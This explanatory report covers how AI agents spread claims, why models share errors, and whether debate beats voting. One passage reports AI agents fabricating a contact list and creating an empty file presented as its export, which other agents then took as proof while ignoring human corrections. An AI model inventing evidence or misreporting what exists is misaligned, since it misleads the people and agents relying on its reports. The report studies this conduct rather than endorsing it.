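# How AI systems pass knowledge, beliefs and values to one another, and the risks when they agree

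## What can pass between AI systems, and what agreement among them means

AI systems built on language models increasingly work in groups. They divide up programming jobs, post to shared message boards and act for different companies in the same transaction. Facts, mistakes, goals and attitudes can pass between them when they read text that other AI systems wrote. Social scientists have long asked how ideas spread through groups of people, whether the members come to think alike, and whether their agreement is a reason to believe them. The same questions apply to groups of AI systems, but the answers may differ because such a group may consist of copies of a single program.

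### Models, agents and where their knowledge sits

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text that continues or answers it. It is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called its weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the model processes billions or trillions of examples during training, and when it makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. The weights hold whatever the model has learned about grammar or chemistry, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model. Developers can later fine-tune the model, which means resuming training on a smaller set of examples to suit it to a special task or change its manner.

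A model's behavior also depends on its context, which is all the text available to it at a given moment, such as the user's question, the conversation so far, documents and the results of earlier steps. The developer usually begins the context with a system prompt, which holds standing instructions such as "answer only from the company's handbook". Two copies of a model with identical weights can therefore behave quite differently if their contexts differ. Once someone clears a copy's context, that copy retains nothing from the conversation.

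An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so a chatbot that only answers does not count as one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides the loop into three steps: the agent plans how to proceed with its task, acts, and observes the outcome. It then starts again. Software around the model turns its output into actions, such as running a command or sending an email, and adds the results to the model's context as text.

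Long jobs don't fit in a single context, so an agent may keep a memory file to read back after a reset. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between knowledge in the weights, data that lasts for a session, and persistent outside sources such as documents and databases. These roughly correspond to a person's education, the papers on their desk and their notebook.

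### Four routes from one system to another

AI systems most commonly change one another through text read in context. For example, agent A writes "the login bug is in the date parser", the software places the message in agent B's context, and B's next outputs depend on it. B's weights don't change, so the effect ends when the context ends. It can fade sooner, because agents tend to lose track of material as a context grows long.

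Text saved to memory lasts longer. If B copies the message into its memory file, or into a folder that the whole team reads, the claim comes back after every reset until someone edits or deletes the file. Agents that never saw A's message can pick it up too. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when o3, an OpenAI model, invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked for the list, Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, created an empty file named as a mailing-list export. Every agent that came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Over four days, the four agents each spent more than eight hours looking for the list before a human stopped them.

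Training on text changes a model's weights. In distillation, developers deliberately train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 such examples. AI-written text can also enter training data unintentionally, when developers collect web pages that contain it. Clearing the context does not undo the changes to the weights, which persist in every session and every copy of the model until further training alters them.

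The remaining route is to copy numbers directly from one system into another, without any text. A program can copy either the weights or the intermediate values that a model computes as it reads. Copied weights last until someone replaces or retrains them, while copied intermediate values last only as long as the session that uses them.

A claim can also move from a short-lived store to a long-lived one. For example, an agent saves a passing remark to a shared file, a developer includes the file in a training set, and the remark ends up in a later model's weights. The claim gets harder to remove at each step. At first, a reset is enough. Once the claim is in a file, someone has to find every copy. Once it is in the weights, developers have to train the model further or return to an older one.

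### Hearing a claim and accepting it

An agent is exposed to a claim or a goal when it receives it, and adopts it when it comes to assert the claim or act on the goal. Suppose one agent writes to another that the test server is down. The second agent has adopted the claim if it postpones its tests and tells a third agent that the server is down, but not if it tries the server, gets a reply and carries on testing. This definition of adoption concerns behaviour and leaves open whether agents have beliefs in the sense that people do. In the AI Village, people repeatedly told the agents that the list did not exist, but the agents went on looking for it. They were repeatedly exposed to a true correction and did not adopt it.

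The difference between hearing a claim and accepting it matters when estimating how fast the claim spreads. If one agent starts with a claim and every informed agent tells one new agent per round, the number of informed agents doubles each round, reaching 2ⁿ after *n* rounds and 1,024 after ten. This is the number of agents that have heard the claim, and it would be the same if the other 1,023 forwarded the message without accepting it.

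Now suppose that agents pass on a claim only if they have adopted it, and that a share *p* of those who hear it adopt it. The expected number of adopters after *n* rounds, including the agent that began, is (1 + *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one half, then after ten rounds about 114 agents have heard the claim, on average, and about 58 of them have adopted it. If *p* is one tenth, the average number of adopters is less than three.

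Even this assumes that a claim is equally likely to persuade someone each time they hear it, however often they have heard it before. That is doubtful for people and may be for agents. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on how opinions change in groups, describes social contagion as spread through "sustained or cumulative social interactions". For example, someone may ignore the first friend who recommends something but follow the fourth. If agents behave the same way, a claim will spread more easily within a team whose members all read one another's messages than along a chain where each agent hears it from only one other.

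### Two causes of agreement

A group is in consensus when all or nearly all of its members give the same answer or hold the same position, whether or not it is right. Suppose a bridge opened in 1923, but a much-copied web page gives the year as 1932, and a model picked up the error in training. Five copies of the model, in separate sessions, all answer 1932 without having read one another's answers. This is agreement from shared origin, which covers common training, prompts and sources.

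In a contrasting case, five agents are built on different models. Alone, three would answer 1923, one 1930 and one 1932. But they share a chat, where the agent with 1932 posts first and confidently, and the other four switch to its answer. This is influence, because the agents agree as a result of reading one another's messages. Someone who sees only the final tally finds five out of five for 1932 in both cases.

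More data of the same kind may not help, as the statisticians Shalizi and Thomas (2010) showed for human networks in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*. They begin with the question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Joey's friend Ian might jump because Joey's example inspires him, because they are both thrill-seekers and became friends through that, or because they are both standing on a bridge that is falling apart. Holding Joey back would tend to keep Ian from jumping only in the first case.

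Their proof assumes an unrecorded trait, such as a taste for thrills, that affects both whom people befriend and what they do. Joey's past behaviour is evidence of his own trait and, because he and Ian are friends, of Ian's trait too. Ian's trait predicts what Ian does next, so Joey's behaviour predicts Ian's later behaviour even if neither influences the other. Observation therefore cannot distinguish influence from similarity between friends without strong assumptions or a good measurement of the trait.

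Teams of agents fit this pattern closely. A company that buys one vendor's model for a whole team has grouped similar agents together, much as thrill-seekers group together by becoming friends. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes another source of false alarms about contagion, environmental confounding, in which people with ties to one another also share outside conditions. For agents, the shared condition might be a document they all consulted.

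Researchers can test experimentally whether agents influence one another, instead of guessing from the final tally of answers. This is rarely possible with people because, as Shalizi and Thomas remark, one usually cannot make one person act to see whether another follows, let alone do it many times. Researchers can come close with agents by running the same agent from the same starting context, once with its neighbours' messages and once without them. If an answer appears in both runs, it does not depend on the messages, but if it appears only when the agent receives them, it comes from influence. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the comparison must be repeated many times.

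Agreement among agents can be equally weak evidence whether they are copies of one another or repeat one another's answers. Suppose a yes-or-no question has two equally likely answers, and each agent is right three times out of four. If five agents reach the same answer independently, the odds that it is right are 3⁵ to 1, or 243 to 1. If the five always answer alike because they are copies, or if four simply repeat the first, the odds are 3 to 1, the same as for one agent. Most real groups fall somewhere between these extremes, and agents that exchange evidence and check it may do better than agents that only exchange answers.

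The remedies, however, are different. Reid and colleagues use the term false consensus for agents that agree on a wrong conclusion. They distinguish a structural pathway, where the agents have the same base model, training or prompts, from a dynamic one, where agents move towards what the others appear to think. Their main remedy for the structural kind is to mix models and prompts. For the dynamic kind they suggest, among other things, that each agent give its first answer before it sees any other. This doesn't help when five copies have the same error in their weights. Mixing models also doesn't guarantee much protection once the agents read each other's output. The AI Village agents came from more than one company, and the imaginary list still spread among them. That is only one anecdote, and Reid and colleagues still consider model diversity a real but limited barrier.

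### How agents exchange messages in 2026

Companies seldom connect agents to each other by design, according to the industry representatives whom Reid and colleagues consulted up to mid-2026. The main exception is programming, where coding tools now start several agents that work on parts of a job in parallel, under another agent that assigns the work. Agents that serve different employees also interact without anyone planning it, through the documents, calendars and codebases they all edit. A comment that one agent leaves in a file, for example, becomes part of another's context. The consultations covered only a selection of marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, so they don't give a complete picture of industry practice.

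One post on a shared board can reach every agent in a single round, while a chain of private messages that doubles the number of agents reached each round needs ten rounds to reach a thousand. The AI Village's group chat is a small shared board run by one operator. On open networks such as Moltbook, a public forum for agents, the agents have no common owner, and an agent may know nothing about who controls the author of a post it reads.

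Agents from different makers also need a protocol, a set of rules for the format, order and meaning of messages. Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open software projects. Under A2A, an agent publishes an "agent card" that lists what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card, sends a task and receives the result, with no human in between. Version 1.0, released in March 2026, added signed cards so that an agent can verify another agent's identity. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), which announced the protocol's move to that foundation in August, lists uses in finance, supply chains and Huawei's phone software. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counts more than 150 supporting organisations.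 Both accounts come from foundations that have hosted the protocol, and an organisation can support a standard without using it much.

A2A lets agents exchange text and data while keeping their memories and weights private. The Linux Foundation stresses that agents can cooperate "without sharing internal memory", though the receiving agent can still save what it was sent to its own memory file. IBM's rival protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, but Sander and colleagues compared nine protocols and found no standard that everyone accepts. They expect a layered set of protocols in the long run.

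*Ripple Effect Protocol* (2025) points out that these protocols deliver messages reliably and securely but have no mechanism for pooling what the agents know or bringing them to a common position. A signed card helps an agent establish who sent a claim, but not whether the claim is true.

Three questions are worth asking about any group of agents linked in one of these ways. How fast does a belief or value spread, counting the agents that adopt it and not just those exposed to it? Does the group hold as many different positions after the exchange as before? Does contact spread errors or correct them? Answering the last question requires a comparison with the same agents working alone, because an error they would all have made anyway has not spread between them.

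## Models that never talk to each other make the same mistakes

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved his jury theorem, which people still cite as a reason to trust majorities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes it as the first and simplest of its kind. It concerns a group that chooses between two answers, such as guilty or innocent, by majority vote. The theorem assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong (competence) and that one voter's mistake makes no other voter's mistake more likely (independence). Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

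If eleven independent voters are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time. The probability that exactly *k* of them are right is C(11, *k*) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ, where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of eleven, and the 92% is the sum of this for *k* from 6 to 11. If the eleven are copies that always answer alike, the majority is right only 70% of the time. The correlation between voters' errors helps to show which case a real group is closer to.

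### The effective number of voters

Give each vote a score of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If voters are right with probability *p*, the variance of one score, which measures how widely it scatters around its mean, is *p*(1 − *p*). The share of right votes in a group of *N* is the average of *N* such scores. The variance of their sum contains *N* single variances, plus a term for each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs of different voters. If the correlation between two voters is ρ, each pair contributes ρ*p*(1 − *p*). Dividing the total by *N*² gives the variance of the average, in the form that *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses:

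*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* × [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

For *M* independent voters, the variance is just *p*(1 − *p*)/*M*. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *M* gives the effective number of voters:

*N*_eff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey statistics, and *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that read images as well as text, credits it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work. With ten voters and a correlation of 0.68, the denominator is 1 + 9 × 0.68 = 7.12, so the ten are equivalent to about 1.4 independent voters. As *N* grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 1.47 here.

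| Correlation ρ | 3 voters | 10 voters | 100 voters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.68 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The formula matches the scatter of the votes but doesn't always predict the accuracy of the majority. Suppose eleven models are always right on 60% of questions, while the other 40% involve a popular misconception and each model gets them right only a quarter of the time. The correlation across all questions is 0.64, so the formula counts the eleven models as about 1.5 voters. A single model is right on 70% of all questions. But on the misconception questions, a majority of the eleven is right only about 3% of the time, so the vote is right on 61% overall.

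The example also illustrates an argument in *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) that the theorem's two assumptions, independence and competence, are in tension. The models err independently within the misconception questions, where they aren't competent. Counting all the questions makes them competent on average, but their errors are then no longer independent. Because of this tension, Dietrich and Spiekermann distrust the conclusion that huge groups are infallible.

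### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. They used models' published answers from two leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. Pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, pairs chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average, against 13% at random.

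Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Students taking the same exam would also pick the same wrong option more than a third of the time. So the comparison shows that models share errors, but not that they share them more than people do.

Kim and colleagues then looked for what predicts whether two models agree on errors. On Hugging Face, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and having the same base architecture, the underlying design of the network, added 7.6. Models of similar size also agreed more. On Helm, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points, while a rise of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added about 5.5. Accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Part of the reason may be that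 a strong model fails mainly on questions with an especially misleading option or a mistake in the answer key, and other strong models fail on those too.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms uses a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviews the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Firms with perfect judgement would also all reject the weakest applicants, so not every exclusion is a mistake. But an applicant whom one model misjudges can't count on another firm's model to judge differently.

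### Ten copies in a prediction market

In a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay out if a given answer is right, and the share price serves as the group's estimate of how likely that answer is. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested a market made up of ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. In each trial the agents traded on 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with one true and one false answer per question. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. The error ranges overlap, so the market may not be worse than a single agent, but it did no better. Market accuracy also stayed between 66% and 70% as the number of agents rose from 5 to 40.

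Each agent saw the current price before it traded, so the market results reflect both the agents' shared origin and their influence on each other. To remove that influence, Begin and colleagues ran agents separately. The errors of two copies of the same model still correlated at 0.68 on average, which makes ten copies only as informative as 1.4 independent forecasters. For pairs from different families (Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM), the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten such agents equivalent to 2.2 independent forecasters.

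The researchers traced much of the correlation to preference optimization, a late stage of training in which developers show a model pairs of answers and adjust it to favour the preferred one. The Allen Institute for AI has released its Tulu 3 models from before and after this stage. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the version with 8 billion weights, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the version with 70 billion. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%, but a panel of copies became less useful relative to a single copy.

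This may be partly because the trained models' answers vary less from run to run. A model normally picks each word with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. If it gave the same answer on every run, its copies' answers would correlate perfectly, whether or not the answer was right. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation in Llama from 0.85 to 0.54, with little loss of accuracy. Begin and colleagues acknowledge that questions about misconceptions may inflate the correlations, and they tested only questions with two answers. The models they tested are also small or old by 2026 standards.

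### Three forecasters from three companies

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested larger models on questions about world events. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, all resolved between 2019 and 2025. He defined a model's error as its probability minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The errors correlated at 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude. At the mean correlation of 0.77, the formula makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. All three also overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

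Spiro ran the models after the events, so the models may have learned some of the outcomes in training. He flagged 27.1% of the questions as probable leaks because all three models were right and nearly certain. Removing these questions barely changed the mean correlation, which was 0.78 without them. The filter would miss a question that had leaked to only one model, but such a leak would tend to make that model's errors less like the others'.

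A bigger problem with the measure is that both models' errors are calculated from the same outcome. Two forecasters who separately answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors, because every outcome gives both the same error. The 0.77 correlation therefore reflects events that were hard for anyone to foresee, as well as shared misjudgements. Still, Metaculus's human forecasters did much better as a group, so much of what the models missed was evidently foreseeable. The humans' Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, was 0.084, against 0.161 for the best model. A perfect score is 0, and a constant answer of 50% scores 0.25.

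If people consult these models, the shared bias could reach human forecasts too. Spiro looked for this in 179 questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. He compared the crowd's forecast from just before that month with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved slightly towards the models' later answers (correlation 0.20), but both could have been moving towards the truth as news came in. Once he controlled for the actual outcome, the remaining shift towards the models was small and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.36).

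This is weak evidence that no bias passed across. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it found, and it covered only unusually skilled forecasters in the first months of ChatGPT. Spiro also averaged the bias in each of five topics, such as technology and health. Across these topics, the models' biases had a correlation of 0.87 with human biases from before ChatGPT, but the resemblance disappeared afterwards. He suggests that the models inherited human biases from their training text. This remains a hypothesis, because the comparison used only five topics and his own permutation test did not find the change significant.

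### Fifteen models vote on Colombian law

Voting among models helps only if they are right on different questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 305 four-option multiple-choice questions to 15 models from about a dozen companies, without internet access. The most common answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

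Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is too strong. The 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy, so the vote was almost ten points better than a model picked at random, and someone who did not know which model was best would have gained from it. The vote beat eleven of the models and lost only to the four strongest, because the weaker models' votes pulled its accuracy down.

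They also infer that the group knows the answer even when voting fails to recover it, because for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. That figure is not evidence of hidden knowledge, since fifteen people guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. Some of the shared errors also come from the test rather than the models. Two of the hardest questions depended on a document that the models never received, and another had a misprint in one of its options.

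Models of similar ability answered most alike. Claude Opus 4.5's answers, for example, were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. This fits the pattern Kim and colleagues found, but the measure here counted right answers as well as wrong ones, and strong models must often agree if they are mostly right.

### Questions without a right answer

For many open-ended requests, such as for a poem or a business idea, similar answers can reduce the variety of what a group of agents proposes, or of what millions of users read, even though the answers are not errors. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and compared different models' responses. The work won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026).

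To compare texts, the researchers used an embedding, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists and equals 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. A single model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Jiang and colleagues also pooled 50 responses from each of 25 models and took the 50 most similar for each request. On average, these came from about eight models, although one might expect a model's answers to resemble each other more than they resemble other models' answers. In the best-known example, the request was "Write a metaphor involving time", and the 25 models mostly replied that time is a river or, less often, a weaver.

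*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models and reanalysed 2,150 of the original responses. The river appeared in 80.5% of the new responses and 90.2% of the reanalysed ones. Weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the reanalysed responses, too few to count as a real second group. The rest used rarer images, such as a thief or a glacier. The concentration on one idea is therefore real, and "time" was among the least varied of the twelve topics tested.

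Schaeffer and colleagues' main criticism is that Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of same-request pairs scored above 0.8, even under a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is about two to three times as many, so some similarity remains after the stricter comparison, but much less than the first one implied.

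Neither study measured how varied people's answers to the same requests would be. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but gave up because they suspected that most submissions came from language models.

They also dispute Jiang and colleagues' view that the remedy has to come from training. Telling the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery reduced the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and they did not test the quality of the answers.

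### Does it help to mix model families?

Reid and colleagues recommended mixing models and prompts to guard against false consensus that comes from a shared origin. The market study gives this some support. Replacing ten copies of one model with ten agents from different model families raised the number of effective voters from 1.4 to 2.2. But at a correlation of 0.40, adding models cannot raise that number above 2.5, so most of the benefit comes from the first few. Ten copies of Llama assigned roles such as sceptic or domain expert reached nearly the same level, 2.05. Their accuracy was 73.2%, against 70.4% without roles, a difference within the margin of error. For competition mathematics, *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) found that giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy brought no gain, and that the strength of the model mattered far more.

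Family differences don't show up in every task. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on Fermi estimation, which means making rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers scattered independently around an average, so averaging them cancelled the scatter but left the model's average error, or bias. The models largely shared these biases, which correlated at 0.83 across questions, or about 0.65 on measures that give less weight to extreme cases. Models of the same family were not detectably more alike than others. In one comparison, averaging across all 15 models did not shrink the bias, whereas independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of almost four. The result barely changed when suspect questions were removed, so mistakes in the answer key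 explained little of it.

Where families do differ, the way votes are counted matters. If a panel contains five versions of one company's model and one model from each of two other companies, the five can outvote the other two with a single shared mistake. *Hidden Clones* proposes voting within each family first, then giving each family one vote. This corrects for unequal family sizes. It has no advantage over an ordinary vote when all families are the same size, and it can't remove a mistake that the families share.

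Mixing models can also reduce accuracy when it brings in weaker voters. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of whether an answer is correct, and formed every panel of three from the five best. The panels were right 88.8% to 89.6% of the time. The best panel beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points but used three times as much computing. Choosing judges whose mistakes fall on different questions might do better, but nobody knows in advance which judge will be wrong on a new question.

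Developers can at least test a proposed panel on questions with known answers, and compare its vote with the answers of its best member as well as its average member. For legal work, Manrique and colleagues expect stronger models, or giving models the relevant legal texts, to help more than a vote. Documents can supply facts that every model in the panel lacks, but a faulty document would mislead them all.

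## Does discussion make groups of models more accurate?

Voting combines the models' answers without correcting any of them. If the models on a panel could read one another's reasoning, one that had made a calculation error might notice it and change its answer. But discussion could also lead models that had the right answer to adopt the error.

### Debate among copies of one model

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed a procedure meant to make models more accurate through discussion. Several copies of a model first answer a question separately. Software then pastes the other copies' answers and reasoning into each copy's context and asks for an updated response. This repeats for a set number of rounds, and the copies have usually converged on one answer by the end.

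In one example, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of the model answers that there are 225 gems, and the other gives the correct total, 595. After receiving the other's working, the first copy corrects the number of rubies but miscalculates the emeralds and gets 560. After another exchange, it changes its answer to 595.

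Three copies of ChatGPT debating for two rounds got 81.8% of arithmetic problems right, compared with 67.0% for a single copy and 69.0% for a vote among three. On school mathematics, accuracy was 85.0% with debate, 77.0% for a single copy and 81.0% with a vote, though the error ranges for debate and the vote overlap. Debate also improved accuracy on exam questions from 63.9% to 71.1%, but Du and colleagues reported no vote for comparison. In some cases every copy began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote on the first answers can't do.

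These results come from a 2023 model. Newer evidence in favour of debate comes largely from systems that add something to the original method. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) describes small models trained to debate. A team that mixed two such models gained an average of 5.0 percentage points from debate and improved on all four tests. The most accurate team averaged 56.9% after debate, against 52.4% for a mixed team without this training, but the most accurate team also contained no copies of the smaller model.

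*HCP-MAD* (2026) combines debate among different models with a weighted final vote. It scored 54.04% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and 52.53% when a simple vote of independent agents replaced the weighted vote. Those percentages fit the 198-question version of the test, where the gap would be three questions. Mixing models isn't enough by itself, since in *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) debates among different small models only occasionally beat debates among copies of the best of them.

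### How much of the gain comes from voting

A debate involves both several agents and an exchange between them. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured the effects of each separately by comparing a vote on five agents' first answers with the vote after debate. They used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and seven tests ranging from arithmetic to medical exam questions.

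Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, later averaged their results over both models and all seven tests. A single agent was right 67.0% of the time, the vote 74.7% and the debate 71.5%. The vote gained 7.7 points over a single agent without any exchange, and discussion lost 3.2 of them. Comparing the debate only with a single agent would hide that loss and credit discussion with a gain of 4.5 points.

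Longer debates tended to do worse. On arithmetic, voting with Qwen gave the right answer 99% of the time, while debate gave it 76% of the time after two rounds and 67% after five. Debate did slightly better than voting in some cases, such as Qwen on medical questions (80.5% against 79.4%). With a larger, 32-billion-weight Qwen model, the two scored almost the same on school mathematics, at 94.0% and 94.3%. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) reports similarly close results for a model of that size on medical questions.

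Du and colleagues had found the opposite on arithmetic. Part of the reason may be that they took a majority vote over only three answers, and when all three differ there is no majority. The two teams also used different models.

Debate costs much more than voting, because each agent has to read the others' messages as well as write its own. Suppose *K* agents answer over *T* rounds, counting the first, and from the second round on each reads the others' latest messages. If *r* is the length of an answer as a share of the question and answer together, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that a debate uses as much text as this number of separate answers:

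*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

With five agents, two rounds and answers as long as the question, this is 10 + 20 × ½, or 20 answers. A fair comparison for that debate is therefore a vote among 20 answers, rather than a single answer or a vote among five.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also audited nine published studies. Multi-agent systems were on average 4.2 points less accurate than baselines that used repeated sampling or a similar budget. They did worse on average in all eight studies with such baselines, but better in one study with a different kind of baseline. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a multi-agent system had beaten a single answer, it had no advantage over repeated sampling. In a new experiment on exam questions, debate scored 1.5 points lower than a vote that used the same amount of text.

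### Why discussion may not move belief towards the truth

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model in which belief behaves like a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its current value. An agent's belief is like an urn with six red balls, for the right answer, and four blue balls, for a wrong one. To answer, the agent draws a ball at random and puts it back, so it is right 60% of the time. When it hears a peer's answer, it adds a ball of the matching colour to its urn.

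If the peer's urn has the same mix, the peer has a 60% chance of answering red, which raises the agent's share of red balls to 7/11, or 64%. The peer has a 40% chance of answering blue, which lowers the share to 6/11, or 55%. The average outcome is 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11, which is exactly 60%. A single discussion moves the agent's belief up or down, but on average discussion doesn't move it closer to the truth.

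Voting on independent answers, by contrast, can make the group more accurate through Condorcet's theorem without improving any agent's belief. When agents add one another's answers to their urns, a run of early answers that happen to be wrong shifts all the agents in the same direction. That shift affects a vote taken after the discussion but not a vote on the first answers. Discussion can therefore reduce the effective number of voters described in the previous section.

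The proof assumes that an agent's peers hold, on average, the same belief as the agent. It also assumes that the agent counts their answers without weighing their reasons, so a sound argument sways it no more than a faulty one. The treasure-chest debate breaks the second assumption, because the copy with the faulty working conceded to the one with the sound working. In Choi and colleagues' tests, however, the average accuracy of the five agents stayed roughly flat from round to round, which suggests that good and bad influence nearly cancelled out.

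A simpler model by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi allows right answers to be more persuasive than wrong ones. Suppose that in each round, 30% of the agents with a wrong answer switch to the right one, and 10% of those with the right answer switch to a wrong one. In a group of 100 with 60 right, 12 agents improve and 6 get worse. If 80 are right at the start, only 6 improve and 8 get worse. Discussion makes the group more accurate only if fewer than 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%, of its agents start out right, and above that it makes the group less accurate. The model assumes that the switching rates don't depend on how many peers are right, which is wrong if agents follow the majority.

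It also matters whether the agents have different evidence to share. If they all see the same question and have no other evidence, their messages can't add any information about the answer beyond what the question provides. Messages may still help, because a model can work out more from a question with more computation, but developers could also use that computation to generate more separate answers.

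Agents can gain more from discussion when they hold different evidence. Suppose three agents each see a different coin toss, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. They can work out the answer by combining all three results, but with any fewer they can only guess. In practice, agents may fail to combine their evidence. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for a question among agents, their debate was more accurate than a set of separate answers that used less compute. But it was less accurate than a control with mismatched message content, and less accurate than random guessing among the four options.

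### DeGroot averaging

Agreement needs neither arguments nor evidence. In a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they hear, usually including their own. If *xⱼ* is agent *j*'s credence, meaning the probability it gives to a claim, and *wᵢⱼ* is the weight that agent *i* gives to agent *j*, then agent *i*'s new credence is:

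*xᵢ*(new) = Σⱼ *wᵢⱼxⱼ*, where the weights for each agent *i* add up to 1

Suppose agents A, B and C give a claim credences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. If each agent weights all three credences equally, they all arrive at 0.6 after one round. If each instead gives A's credence a weight of 0.5 and the other two 0.25 each, they all arrive at 0.45 + 0.15 + 0.075 = 0.675. The group agrees in both cases, but neither result depends on whether the claim is true. If the claim is false, C's original credence of 0.3 was more accurate than either shared value.

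Averaging can still improve accuracy when the starting errors scatter around the truth and cancel out. But the accuracy then comes from the starting credences, which someone could have averaged without any discussion.

In a larger network, where each agent hears only some of the others, agreement takes more rounds. The agents still reach it as long as messages can travel from every agent to every other, directly or through others, and at least one agent gives some weight to its own opinion. The final opinion is a weighted average of the initial opinions, with more weight given to more central agents.

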